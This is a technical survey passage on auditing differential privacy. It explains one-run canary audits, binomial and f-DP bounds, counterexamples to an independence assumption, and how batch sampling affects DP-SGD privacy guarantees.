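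Their band also narrows where errors are rare, but covering the whole curve still takes many runs in the tail. In the running example, certifying ε = 4.1 at δ = 10^-5 would take about ten billion runs on each dataset, compared with 100 million for a single threshold chosen in advance.

The survey's statement is therefore out of date for a single pair of datasets. Askin and colleagues give a confidence region for one point on the curve, valid for large samples, and Kutta and colleagues test a claimed curve. The two papers with bands cover the whole curve at any sample size, under the conditions above. None of these methods covers all pairs of adjacent datasets, which Shi and Ma leave as an open problem.

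They also prove that no fixed number of runs is enough to reliably estimate the curve's value at a false positive rate of exactly zero. If two normal distributions barely overlap, an attacker still can't be certain which one produced an output. Cutting off the overlap would make the attacker certain. But for any fixed number of runs, the overlap can be so small that the runs don't reliably show whether it has been cut off.

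## One-run audits under pure and approximate DP

Most of the audits described so far need hundreds or thousands of runs, which is impractical when each run trains a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the repeated runs with many canaries in a single run. Earlier auditors had tried this, but without a proof that the resulting bounds were valid.

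### The procedure

1. The auditor chooses m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it. Any other training data always stays in.
2. The auditor runs the mechanism once on the resulting dataset.
3. Each canary gets a score for how strongly the output suggests that it was present. An attacker who sees only the final model can use the drop in the model's loss on the canary over the course of training. One who sees every update can add up the dot products between the updates and the canary's clipped gradients.
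4. The auditor guesses "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, making r guesses in total, and abstains on the other canaries.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

This version tests add-or-remove adjacency. For replacement adjacency, each coin chooses between two versions of a record.

### Why the usual intervals fail

Clopper-Pearson limits on the false positive and false negative rates across the canaries require independent trials, as Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*. In a one-run audit, the guesses are not independent because they all depend on the same output and the same random noise. Abstaining adds more dependence, because the auditor ranks the scores and one canary's score can push another out of the group that gets a guess.

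Suppose a mechanism publishes its whole dataset in one run out of ten and publishes nothing otherwise. It satisfies approximate DP with ε = 0 at δ = 0.1. If an auditor with 1,000 canaries sees the dataset, they guess all 1,000 correctly. With about 500 canaries in and 500 out, the Clopper-Pearson limit on each error rate is 0.74%, and the standard formula at δ = 0.1 gives ε ≥ 4.8. This false result occurs in 10% of audits, although the stated confidence level allows only 5%. In 1,000 separate runs, the dataset would appear about 100 times, and the auditor would measure the leak correctly.

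The auditor could also treat all m canaries as one large change to the dataset. This is valid, but they would have to divide the resulting bound by m, as Jagielski and colleagues did with their k poisoned copies. With 1,000 canaries, the bound would be close to zero.

### The binomial bound for pure DP

Steinke and colleagues avoid both problems by taking the output as given and asking how likely each coin flip is in light of it. Before the run, each canary is in or out with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, once the auditor has seen the output,

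P(in | output, other coins) = 1 / (1 + P(output | out, other coins) / P(output | in, other coins))

The two datasets in the ratio on the right differ only in this canary, so pure ε-DP keeps the ratio between e^-ε and e^ε. The probability that the canary was included therefore lies between 1/(e^ε + 1) and e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The same limits apply to the probability that it was left out, so any guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

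This limit holds whatever the output was and however the other coins landed. If the auditor checks the guesses one by one, each new guess has at most this chance of being correct, regardless of the results so far. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach a given count v than the number of heads in r independent flips of a coin with this bias:

P(at least v correct) ≤ P(Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v)

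Abstentions cause no difficulty, because the output determines which canaries the auditor guesses, and the argument already takes the output as given.

To test a claim of ε = 1 with 1,000 guesses, the auditor compares the number of correct guesses with a binomial distribution whose success probability is 73.1%. Its mean is 731 and its standard deviation is 14. The probability of 754 or more correct guesses is about 5.4%, and the probability of 755 or more is about 4.6%, so the auditor needs at least 755 to reject the claim at 95% confidence. That is an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 81% for 100 guesses and 73.8% for 10,000. To report a lower bound instead of testing one claim, the auditor finds the largest ε they can reject with the observed count.

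Randomized response attains the bound exactly, because when it reports each canary's coin flip independently, the number of correct reports has this binomial distribution. So no method that uses only the number of correct guesses can improve on the bound for pure DP. At ε = 1 and with 1,000 canaries, the auditor would typically guess 731 correctly and report ε ≥ 0.88. An audit with 1,000 separate runs on each dataset gave 0.86.

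Other mechanisms come close to the bound only if the auditor abstains on some canaries. Suppose a mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to each canary's coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. An auditor who guesses on all 1,000 canaries is correct 69.7% of the time and can report a lower bound on ε of about 0.72. Outputs below 0 or above 1 have the full likelihood ratio of e, and about 684 canaries produce them. Guessing only on those canaries raises the accuracy to 73.1% and the reported lower bound to about 0.86, even though there are fewer guesses.

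Steinke and colleagues tried several values of r and reported the best result, so the true confidence is somewhat lower than stated. They also give a version of the theorem that lets the auditor choose r after seeing the scores.

### The penalty for δ above zero

Approximate DP allows rare outputs that completely reveal a canary's coin flip, and the argument from Bayes' rule fails for these outputs. For each canary, they have probability at most 2δ, with δ for outputs that reveal its presence and δ for outputs that reveal its absence. Across m canaries, the expected number of these failures is at most 2mδ.

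The definition doesn't limit how the failures cluster. They could occur one at a time, or a large group could occur together in a few unlucky runs. Steinke and colleagues look for the worst case, in which exactly i failures occur together with probability 2mδ/i and none occur otherwise. If W is the binomial count from the pure-DP bound, the probability of at least v correct guesses is at most

P(W ≥ v) + 2mδ × max over i of [P(W ≥ v - i) - P(W ≥ v)] / i

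The difference in brackets is at most 1 and i is at least 1, so the extra term never exceeds 2mδ. It is usually much smaller, because a few failures are rarely enough to turn an ordinary count into a surprising one.

The extra term grows with m, so adding canaries can eventually weaken the result. The table shows the lower bound at 95% confidence when the auditor guesses correctly on every canary.

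| Canaries | δ = 0 | δ = 10^-5 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 0.47 |

At δ = 0.01, even perfect guesses on 100 canaries cannot refute a claim of ε = 1, and adding canaries lowers the bound.

Abstaining makes the penalty worse, because the extra term counts all m canaries, not only the r that receive guesses. If all v correct guesses come from one cluster of failures, the extra term is about 2mδ/v. Since v can't exceed r, even a perfect score leaves a probability of at least about 2mδ/r that chance explains it. With δ = 10^-5 and 1,000 guesses, this probability reaches 5% at 2.5 million canaries, where the bound becomes zero. Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with Gaussian noise and r fixed at 1,000. As they added canaries, the guesses became more accurate, but the bound eventually fell to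 zero.

Xiang and colleagues also tested a form of randomized response with ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.01. It reveals each coin flip completely with probability 1% and otherwise reports it truthfully 96.1% of the time. The auditor guessed on a fifth of the canaries. About 96% of the guesses should be correct, but the paper reports that the bound gave no meaningful result above 100 canaries. The formula implies that smaller audits would fail too. With m canaries, r = m/5 guesses and δ = 0.01, the term 2mδ/r is 10%, so no number of correct guesses can reach 95% confidence.

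A small change to an example by Steinke and colleagues shows that the penalty is not just an artifact of the proof. The mechanism picks a fifth of the canaries at random. In one run out of 20, it prints their true coin flips, and in the others it prints random guesses. It exposes each canary with probability 1/5 × 1/20 = 1%, so it satisfies ε = 0 at δ = 0.01. But it produces a perfect score in 5% of runs, so an auditor who sees a perfect score can't rule out this mechanism at 95% confidence.

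Xiang and colleagues' method, which uses the full trade-off curve, gave a tight result on their randomized response test. But it relies on a theorem that no mechanism can beat one whose canaries leak independently. A mechanism that publishes its whole dataset in one run out of ten contradicts this theorem, because it lets the auditor get every guess right far more often than independent leaks would.

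### The running example in a single run

Steinke and colleagues applied their bound to an idealized Gaussian mechanism that adds noise of standard deviation 2 to a value of +1 or -1 for each canary. This is the running example on a different scale. If the auditor guesses on every canary, 69.1% of the guesses are correct, which corresponds to ε = 0.81, the same value as for the midpoint attack over many runs.

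Abstaining on most canaries raises the lower bound on ε a great deal. With 100,000 canaries and δ = 10^-5, the best lower bound is 2.675, compared with the true ε of 4.377. It comes from 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are correct.

Most of this gap comes from converting accuracy into ε. An accuracy of 95.3% corresponds to ε = 3.01 before any statistical correction. Allowing for chance lowers this to 2.81, and the δ penalty accounts for the rest. The conversion treats all 1,510 guesses as equally informative, as they would be under randomized response, but under Gaussian noise the strongest evidence comes from the few scores that are most extreme.

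The auditor can't fix this by guessing only on those scores. To reach the 98.8% accuracy that corresponds to ε = 4.377, the auditor would have to guess on only about 13 of the 100,000 canaries. That would make 2mδ/r about 15%, so even if every guess were correct, the audit would give no positive lower bound on ε at 95% confidence.

### Three mechanisms that one run cannot audit

The failures above depend on δ. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) set δ to zero and showed that, as the number of guesses grows, the bound approaches the true ε exactly when the expected share of correct guesses approaches e^ε/(e^ε + 1). An audit with many separate runs can always approach the true ε, given the best datasets and the best attack, but a one-run audit sometimes can't, even with the best possible strategy.

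They give three examples with infinite ε. A tight audit of these would need nearly perfect guesses, but one run gives the auditor little or no advantage over random guessing.

Name and Shame picks one record at random and prints it. The auditor then knows one canary's coin flip for certain and nothing about the rest. One correct guess isn't enough to reject even ε = 0, because a random guess is right half the time. Rejecting it at 95% confidence takes at least five correct guesses. If the auditor makes 1,000 guesses, one certain and the rest random, the expected accuracy is only 50.05%.

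The All or Nothing mechanism outputs the whole dataset with probability p and outputs nothing otherwise. The expected accuracy of the auditor's guesses is 1/2 + p/2. If p is 1%, an auditor with one run has a 99% chance of seeing nothing.

XOR takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last from the output, so the mechanism isn't private. In a one-run audit, however, all the entries are random. This makes the output independent of each single entry, so each guess has a 50% chance of being right.

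### Where the gap comes from

These examples correspond to three differences between the definition of differential privacy and what a one-run audit measures. The definition covers the most exposed person, the most revealing output, and an attacker who knows everyone else's data. A one-run audit measures the exposure of many canaries at once, from whatever output the run produces, and its attacker doesn't know which other canaries are in the dataset. Keinan and colleagues call the effect of this missing knowledge "interference".

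They make this precise with the distributional privacy loss, which is the log-likelihood ratio between "in" and "out" for a given canary and output when all the other coins are still random. If a canary's loss is ℓ, the best guess about it is correct with probability e^|ℓ|/(e^|ℓ| + 1). An auditor who must make k guesses does best by choosing the k canaries with the largest |ℓ|, and the accuracy is then the average of this probability over those canaries and over all outputs.

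Abstaining helps when only some canaries are well exposed, because the auditor can ignore the rest. It doesn't make an uninformative output reveal more, or give the auditor the missing information about the other canaries.

A tight audit therefore requires that, for every value below the true ε, the number of canaries whose |ℓ| is at least that value grow without limit as the auditor adds canaries. It is enough for a constant share of canaries to reach each such value, or a shrinking share if their number still grows without limit.

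Mechanisms that process each record separately, such as randomized response and Laplace noise on individual records, always meet this condition because the other canaries don't affect a record's output. The Gaussian test by Steinke and colleagues also processes each canary separately, but its bound was still far from tight at δ = 10^-5, so meeting the condition for pure DP doesn't guarantee a tight audit under approximate DP. Keinan and colleagues expect their limits to apply to approximate DP too, and note that δ may add a further gap.

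By contrast, an exact count of the canaries in the dataset has infinite ε, but reveals little about which ones were included. With n canaries, an auditor's guesses from one run have an accuracy of at most 1/2 + 1/(2√n), which is 55% for 100 canaries and 50.5% for 10,000. Adding noise to the count can only lower the accuracy.

### Reducing interference

DP-SGD sums gradients, so canaries can interfere with one another. The usual remedy is to give each canary a gradient that is nonzero in only one coordinate, different for each canary. This removes the interference but limits the number of canaries to the number of model parameters.

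Keinan and colleagues show that several canaries can share a coordinate. In a simplified mechanism that reports an exact count for each group of canaries, the count reveals which canaries in a group were included when all or none of them were. For a group of eight, this happens with probability 1/128. With enough groups, the auditor finds many such groups and abstains on the rest. One-run audits of this mechanism are tight if and only if the group size grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of canaries.

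They tested the idea on DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a guarantee of ε = 2 at δ = 10^-5. The auditor made 100 guesses. With one canary per coordinate, the average bound over 200 experiments was 0.49, and with eight it was 0.62. Beyond a certain number of canaries per coordinate, interference outweighed the benefit of having more to choose from.

Their other remedy is an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns each canary's true coin flip before moving to the next one. The bound remains valid because the pure-DP limit on each guess holds even for someone who knows the other coins. Suppose a mechanism reports the XOR of each pair of canaries. An ordinary one-run auditor learns nothing from it, but an adaptive auditor can abstain on one canary in each pair, learn its coin flip, and then guess the other with certainty.

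In a simpler test with a single DP-SGD step on the full dataset, the adaptive audit gave higher bounds than the ordinary one. The ordinary bound fell when more than five canaries shared a coordinate, but the adaptive bound kept rising as more canaries shared each coordinate.

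## One-run audits under f-DP and Gaussian DP

The binomial bound is much weaker for Gaussian noise, because it describes the mechanism by a single (ε, δ) pair and includes a penalty for δ. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) replaces the pair with a whole trade-off curve. Its audit keeps the coin flips, attack and guesses of Steinke and colleagues and changes only the calculation that turns the number of correct guesses into a privacy parameter.

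### How accurate one guess can be

Under pure ε-DP, a guess about a canary is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), whatever the output was. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because an extreme output can settle the question almost completely. But f-DP does limit how often such outputs occur. Let q be the probability of some event, and let p be the probability that the event occurs and the guess about one canary is right. Then

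p ≤ 1 - f(q - p)

Here q - p is the probability that the event occurs and the guess is wrong. The same outputs lead to right and wrong guesses, depending only on whether the canary was in the dataset, so the trade-off curve connects the two probabilities. For μ = 1, the limit works out as follows:

| Probability of the event | Largest possible share of right guesses within it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.1% |
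| 50% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 90.3% |
| 1% | 95.8% |

The top row shows the accuracy of the midpoint attack. Under pure DP with ε = 1, the share would be 73.1% in every row. The lower rows matter because an f-DP mechanism may concentrate its leaks in a small share of its runs. In those runs the guesses can all be unusually accurate, so a binomial distribution with a success probability of 69.1% can understate how often a high count of correct guesses occurs.

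### From one guess to the number of correct guesses

To handle this dependence, Mahloujifar and colleagues relate the probabilities of neighboring counts. Suppose the auditor makes r guesses about m canaries. Pick one canary at random. Let A(j) be the probability that the auditor guessed it correctly and got at least j guesses right in total. Let B(j) be the probability that the auditor guessed it wrongly and still got at least j right. If the canary's coin had landed the other way and the output had stayed the same, a wrong guess would become right and the total would rise by one. The limit on one guess therefore gives

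A(j + 1) ≤ 1 - f(B(j))

Under pure DP, the steep part of the curve turns this into A(j + 1) ≤ e^ε B(j), and the binomial distribution of Steinke and colleagues satisfies it with equality. For other curves there is no formula for the resulting distribution, so the audit tests a claimed curve numerically. If the auditor got v guesses right, the test runs as follows:

1. It supposes that the claim is true and that a count of v or more has a probability of 5%. This gives starting values for A(v) and B(v).
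2. It inverts the inequality to find the smallest B(v - 1) that is compatible with A(v). If high counts are that common, slightly lower counts must be common too.
3. It updates A(v - 1) and repeats the step for every lower count down to zero.
4. It compares A(0) + B(0) with r/m, the chance that a random canary receives a guess. If the sum is at least r/m, a probability above 5% would be impossible, so the auditor rejects the claim.

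As in other f-DP audits, the auditor tests an ordered family of curves and converts the strongest guarantee that passes into a lower bound on ε at the chosen δ. Because δ is used only in this conversion, adding canaries brings no penalty. In simulations with 100 to ten million canaries, the bound kept improving as their number grew, while Steinke and colleagues' bound eventually fell.

The method also works when each guess has more than two possible answers. The auditor prepares k candidate records for each canary, inserts one of them at random, and asks the attacker which one it was. When a guess is wrong, any of the other k - 1 candidates could be the true one, so the limit becomes p ≤ 1 - f((q - p)/(k - 1)). Here μ is the parameter for replacing one candidate with another, not for adding or removing a record. At μ = 1, an attacker can pick the right record out of 10 at most 33% of the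 time, compared with 10% by chance, and out of 100 at most 8.7% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Each guess can therefore carry more information, which helps when the auditor can insert only a few canaries.

### How close the f-DP audit comes

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared three ways of auditing a Gaussian mechanism in one run. Pointwise testing applies the method of Steinke and colleagues to 60 values of δ between 10^-9 and 10^-3, and rejects a Gaussian curve if any of the 60 (ε, δ) pairs fails. The tests don't need a correction for multiple testing, because they all use the same guesses and each rejects when the number of correct guesses passes a threshold. Rejecting when any test fails is therefore the same as running only the test with the lowest threshold, which is valid on its own.

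| Noise σ | Canaries | True ε at δ = 10^-5 | Steinke and colleagues | Pointwise testing | f-DP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

These idealized figures use the expected number of correct guesses for the best possible attacker and the number of guesses that gives the highest bound, so results from a real audit of the same size would vary around them. The row with σ = 1 is the running example.

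Testing (ε, δ) pairs one at a time hardly helps, because the calculation involves events of many different probabilities, and each pair matches the Gaussian curve at only one of those probabilities. The f-DP test can use the exact limit at every step.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

The f-DP test still falls 0.76 short of the true value in the running example. Mahloujifar and colleagues think the numerical test causes this gap. Its starting values describe a mechanism that sometimes produces exactly v correct guesses but never more, and no real mechanism behaves like that.

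A better algorithm could close only part of the gap, however. In one of their examples, with σ = 1 and 100,000 canaries, the auditor makes 1,500 guesses and gets 1,429 right. A different mechanism could publish nothing in nine runs out of ten, and in the remaining runs pick 1,500 of the coin flips at random and report each one truthfully with probability 95.3%. This mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with μ of about 0.82, which converts to ε ≈ 3.5, yet it gives the auditor at least 1,429 right answers in slightly more than 5% of all runs. An audit at 95% confidence that uses only the number of correct guesses therefore can't prove a lower bound on μ above about 0.82, however exact its calculation. Making fewer guesses raises this limit but also increases the sampling error.

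### An audit for independent guesses

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, reached tighter results by assuming that the errors on different canaries are independent. They treat the mechanism as a noisy communication channel, in which each coin flip is the bit sent and the auditor's guess is the bit received.

The paper calculates, for any trade-off curve, the largest mutual information between an attacker's guess and the coin flip. In the running example it is 0.109 bits per canary. This limit implies a minimum error rate, because a guess with error rate e carries at least 1 - h(e) bits, where h(e) = -e log₂ e - (1 - e) log₂(1 - e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. An attacker limited to 0.109 bits must therefore be wrong at least 30.9% of the time. The two error rates on the Gaussian curve are also equal at 30.9%, so for this mechanism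 the mutual information calculation gives a number that can be read directly from the curve.

If the errors are independent, the auditor can compare their number with a binomial distribution that has this minimum as its success probability. The calculation then amounts to the μ audit for repeated runs, with canaries in place of runs. When the counts match their expected values, it gives these bounds for the running example at 95% confidence:

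| Canaries | Bound on μ | ε converted from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 4.3 |

The auditor guesses on every canary and fixes the threshold at the midpoint, without searching over thresholds or numbers of guesses. Xiang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the bound is close to the true ε for Gaussian noise.

They also report that their audit needs only about a tenth as many canaries as the older method on randomized response and the Laplace mechanism. The statistics don't easily explain this reduction. On randomized response, both methods compare the same count with nearly the same binomial distribution, apart from a δ penalty that is tiny at δ = 10^-5. For the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1 and 1,000 canaries, the new calculation gives a bound of about 0.85, compared with about 0.86 for the binomial bound with the best number of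 abstentions. The reported difference may come from how the experiments set up the older method.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that a one-run audit needs enough canaries for a precise estimate and a mechanism with at least as many independent noise sources as canaries. They advise auditors always to avoid interference between canaries, because it makes the guesses less accurate and the error count more variable. This advice is too strict for auditors who can abstain from guessing, because Keinan and colleagues got higher bounds with several canaries per coordinate.

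### Adding abstentions with order statistics

The same group later extended the independent model to auditors who abstain. The extended method, which gave a tight result on randomized response with δ = 0.01, has three parts.

Any symmetric trade-off curve f has a base pair of distributions, P and Q, on the interval from 0 to 1 whose trade-off curve is f. P is uniform, and Q has the cumulative distribution function f(1 - x) below 1, with any remaining probability at 1. By Blackwell's theorem, processing a draw from P or Q can reproduce an f-DP mechanism's outputs on two adjacent datasets.

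According to a dominance theorem, no f-DP mechanism produces a low number of errors more often than one that handles each canary separately, drawing from Q if the canary is in the dataset and from P if it is out. If this is true, the auditor can calculate the probability of a result as though the canaries leaked independently, even when they don't.

**Order statistics.** The auditor scores each canary by the size of its log-likelihood ratio and guesses only for the r canaries with the highest scores. The highest remaining score is the cut-off. Given the cut-off, the r scores above it are independent draws from the part of the score distribution above it. The number of wrong guesses is therefore binomial, and each guess is wrong with probability equal to the average error rate above the cut-off. Averaging over the possible cut-offs gives the exact probability of making no more errors than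 the auditor observed.

This last calculation is correct when the canaries are independent. Unlike the binomial bound, it takes into account that guesses with extreme scores should be more accurate. In the running example, only 13.1% of guesses are wrong for the fifth of canaries with the most extreme scores. With 10,000 canaries, guessing only on that fifth gives a bound of about μ = 0.95, nearly the same as guessing on all of them.

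The published simulations are consistent with this. On the Gaussian mechanism, the bound approached the true ε as the number of canaries grew, while the bounds from the audits of Steinke et al. and Mahloujifar et al. remained lower. On the Laplace mechanism, both this audit and the binomial bound were tight. In a test with 100,000 canaries and μ = 0.8, this audit's bound always rose with more guesses, whereas the binomial bound peaked at an intermediate number. The audit also handled Gaussian noise with sub-sampling.

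### Testing the dominance theorem

The mechanism that publishes its whole dataset in one run out of ten contradicts this theorem, but a mechanism can also contradict it while satisfying pure DP. Suppose a mechanism reports every coin flip through randomized response with ε = 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise publishes nothing. An attacker who answers "present" only when the mechanism reports that a canary was in the dataset has a false positive rate of 13.4% and a false negative rate of 63.4%. At that false positive rate, the Gaussian curve for μ = 1 requires a false negative rate of at least 54.2%, which the attacker's rate exceeds. The other corner of the mechanism's curve mirrors this one, so the mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1, and with any μ of at least 0.76.

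With 10,000 canaries, independent Gaussian channels with μ = 1 would give about 6,915 right guesses, and an audit based on them rejects μ = 1 from about 6,991 upwards. In half of its runs, the correlated mechanism gives about 7,311. The audit would therefore reject a true claim 50% of the time, although its stated error rate is 5%. With 1,000 canaries, it would still do so in about 43% of runs. With 10,000, the false rejections typically come with a bound of μ ≥ 1.19, which converts to ε of about 5.3 for a mechanism whose true ε is at most 1. (The Gaussian conversion accounts for much of that excess, but the bound on μ is wrong as well.)

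The theorem is stated for every f-DP mechanism, but its proof in the appendix also assumes that knowing which of the other guesses were right never makes the next guess more accurate than the best attack on a single channel. The correlated mechanism violates this assumption, because a high success rate on the other canaries shows that the mechanism has published something. The appendix gives a similar counterexample, which releases all the bits with probability δ, but calls it contrived. It also calls the assumption a principle that auditors can enforce, but auditors who choose the canaries still can't control how unfamiliar code behaves from one run to the next.

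The assumption also isn't enough once the auditor abstains. The proof replaces each guess with one from a fresh, independent channel. The replacement is supposed to be at least as accurate, but it is less accurate when the original guess has an extreme score. In the running example with the top fifth of scores, the original guesses are wrong 13.1% of the time and the replacements 30.9%.

The theorem can fail for this reason. For example, a mechanism might have two equally likely kinds of run. In one, it reports each coin flip with 70% accuracy. In the other, it chooses about half of the coin flips at random, reports those with 90% accuracy and releases nothing about the rest. The auditor's guesses are wrong 30% of the time in both kinds of run, independently of each other, so the assumption holds. But if the auditor guesses on only the 400 best-scoring canaries out of 1,000, independent channels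 with the same trade-off curve would give about 70 errors, and the audit would reject at 57 or fewer. The second kind of run gives about 40 errors, so the audit would again reject a true claim about half the time.

The results for Gaussian noise, Laplace noise and randomized response still hold, because the mechanism in those simulations handles each bit separately. More generally, the order-statistics calculation is valid if the mechanism's whole output can be generated by processing independent draws from the base pair, one for each canary. If the auditor guesses on every canary, the weaker assumption in the appendix is enough. Even when neither condition is certain, a rejection is somewhat informative. If a developer says that the code adds independent Gaussian noise with μ = 1, a rejection is evidence that the code does something else, though not that it violates Gaussian DP.

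No statistical refinement can remove the need for some such assumption. Suppose a mechanism performs the running example with probability 1/10 and otherwise publishes nothing. Its δ is a tenth of the running example's at every ε, so its true ε at δ = 10^-5 is only 3.80. When it does publish, its output looks exactly like the running example's. An audit that reported more than 3.80 on the running example over half the time would therefore overstate this mechanism's ε in more than 5% of runs, for any number of canaries and any attack. One-run audits that typically report 4.2 or 4.3 must rule out such mechanisms in advance.

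### Using the scores themselves

All of these audits reduce each canary's score to a guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the scores and models their distribution. Its audit is for DP-SGD when the auditor can see every update.

Each canary's score is again a sum of dot products between its gradient direction and the noisy gradients, here divided by √T for T training steps. If the canary is absent, each dot product is only Gaussian noise. If it is present, each step includes it with probability q, and its clipped gradient then adds C, the clipping limit. With noise of standard deviation σC per step, the scores have these distributions:

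| Canary | Mean of the score | Variance of the score | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | σ²C² | exactly Gaussian |
| Present | √T qC | σ²C² + q(1 - q)C² | nearly Gaussian for large T |

The second shape follows from the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent contributions of similar size is approximately Gaussian. The largest difference between the true and Gaussian cumulative probabilities shrinks roughly as 1/√T. In the main experiment, with 2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 8.2% and σ = 2.62, the estimated error in the relevant tail was about 2 × 10^-8, a few hundred times smaller than δ = 10^-5.

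The auditor uses the scores of the present and absent canaries to build a 95% confidence region for the two means and two standard deviations. Each point in the region describes a pair of Gaussian distributions with a known ε at the chosen δ, and the auditor reports the smallest ε.

This simple model holds exactly when the canary's clipped gradient always has norm C and the other training records contribute nothing in the canary's coordinate. The auditor can guarantee the first condition by using a single-coordinate gradient, but can't guarantee the second. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of absent canaries with 500 simulations that had no other records, and found a difference only in the extreme tails, where there were few scores. The audit also treats the scores as independent draws, so its result would also be misleading for a mechanism that leaks only in some runs. The main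 experiments use a tighter confidence region, which comes from resampling the scores and has the stated confidence only for large samples.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with a proved ε of 8, the audit gave a lower bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the f-DP test and 3.33 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. It got more from 100 canaries than either of the others did from nearly 2,500. Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three errors into the training while still claiming ε = 8:

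| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scaled to half the clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only the new audit detected all three. The f-DP test missed the extra steps, and the method of Steinke and colleagues missed every error.

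Even with unlimited canaries, the bound would stay below 8. With the main experiment's settings, the formulas for the two distributions give an ε of about 7.5. The sum weights every step equally, unlike the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute their gains to keeping information that is lost when an auditor uses only guesses. The running example suggests that assuming independent Gaussian scores matters more. With 1,000 canaries, an audit that makes this assumption but uses only right and wrong guesses gives a bound of μ = 0.86, or ε ≈ 3.7. Using the scores themselves, with the noise level known, raises the bound to μ ≈ 0.90, or ε ≈ 3.9. The f-DP test, which doesn't assume independence, reaches ε = 3.61 with 100,000 canaries. The published comparison on DP-SGD includes neither of the audits based on independent channels, so it can't separate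 the two effects.

The approach also works for training methods that add noise that is correlated across steps, such as DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). The auditor can reverse the known correlation to recover outputs with independent noise, then weight each output by the canary's known effect on it. If the two conditions hold, the score is exactly Gaussian whether the canary is present or absent, so the audit doesn't need the central limit theorem.

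## Sub-sampling and many training steps

In the audit that modeled canary scores directly, each training step used a canary only with probability q. Most of the other audits so far tested mechanisms that process all their data every time. DP-SGD draws a random batch at each step, and its proved ε depends on both the amount of noise and how the code draws the batch.

### Five ways to form a batch

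The table assumes an epoch of b steps, enough to go through the dataset about once, and a batch size of B.

| Scheme | How batches form | Uses of one record per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | At each step, every record joins the batch independently with probability q | Varies |
| Fixed size, without replacement | Each step draws B different records at random | Varies |
| Fixed size, with replacement | Each step makes B separate draws, so a record can appear twice in one batch | Varies |
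| Shuffling | The code puts the records in random order, cuts the list into batches of B and goes through them in turn | Exactly one |
| Balls-in-bins | Each record goes into one of b batches, chosen at random and independently of the others | Exactly one |

Balls-in-bins either keeps the same batches in every epoch or randomly reassigns the records to batches each epoch. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) uses the second version, which makes the epochs independent copies of one mechanism.

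Poisson sampling has the best-understood guarantee, but it needs random access to the whole dataset. Its batches also vary in size, while GPU software works best with fixed sizes. Many developers therefore shuffle the data instead, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes shuffling as still the standard choice in deep learning. Some developers who shuffle report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given.

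### Why one μ no longer describes the curve

Suppose the running example uses the canary only a quarter of the time. Without the canary in the dataset, the output follows a normal distribution with mean 0, as before. With it, the mean is 1 in a quarter of the runs and 0 in the rest, so the output follows a mixture of two normal distributions. At false positive rate α, the lowest possible false negative rate is

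(1 - q)(1 - α) + q f(α)

where f is the Gaussian curve for μ = 1. The first term covers the runs that skip the canary, in which the attacker can do no better than guess blindly.

Sub-sampling lowers the true ε at δ = 10^-5 from 4.377 to 2.71. It also makes the threshold matter again, as these values from exact error rates show:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Implied μ | ε converted from μ | ε from the (ε, δ) formula |
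|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 40.4% | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.4% | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.7% | 0.42 | 1.63 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.67% | 0.53 | 2.11 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.036% | 0.62 | 2.53 | 2.41 |

As in Koskela and Mohammadi's example, the implied μ keeps rising with the threshold, here towards 1, because an extreme output almost certainly comes from a run that used the canary. Above a threshold of about 4.5, the converted ε exceeds the true value. The smallest μ that covers the whole curve is therefore 1, the same as without sub-sampling, and Gaussian DP gives a single step no credit for skipping the canary three times out of four. (As noted earlier, μ describes whole training runs much better.)

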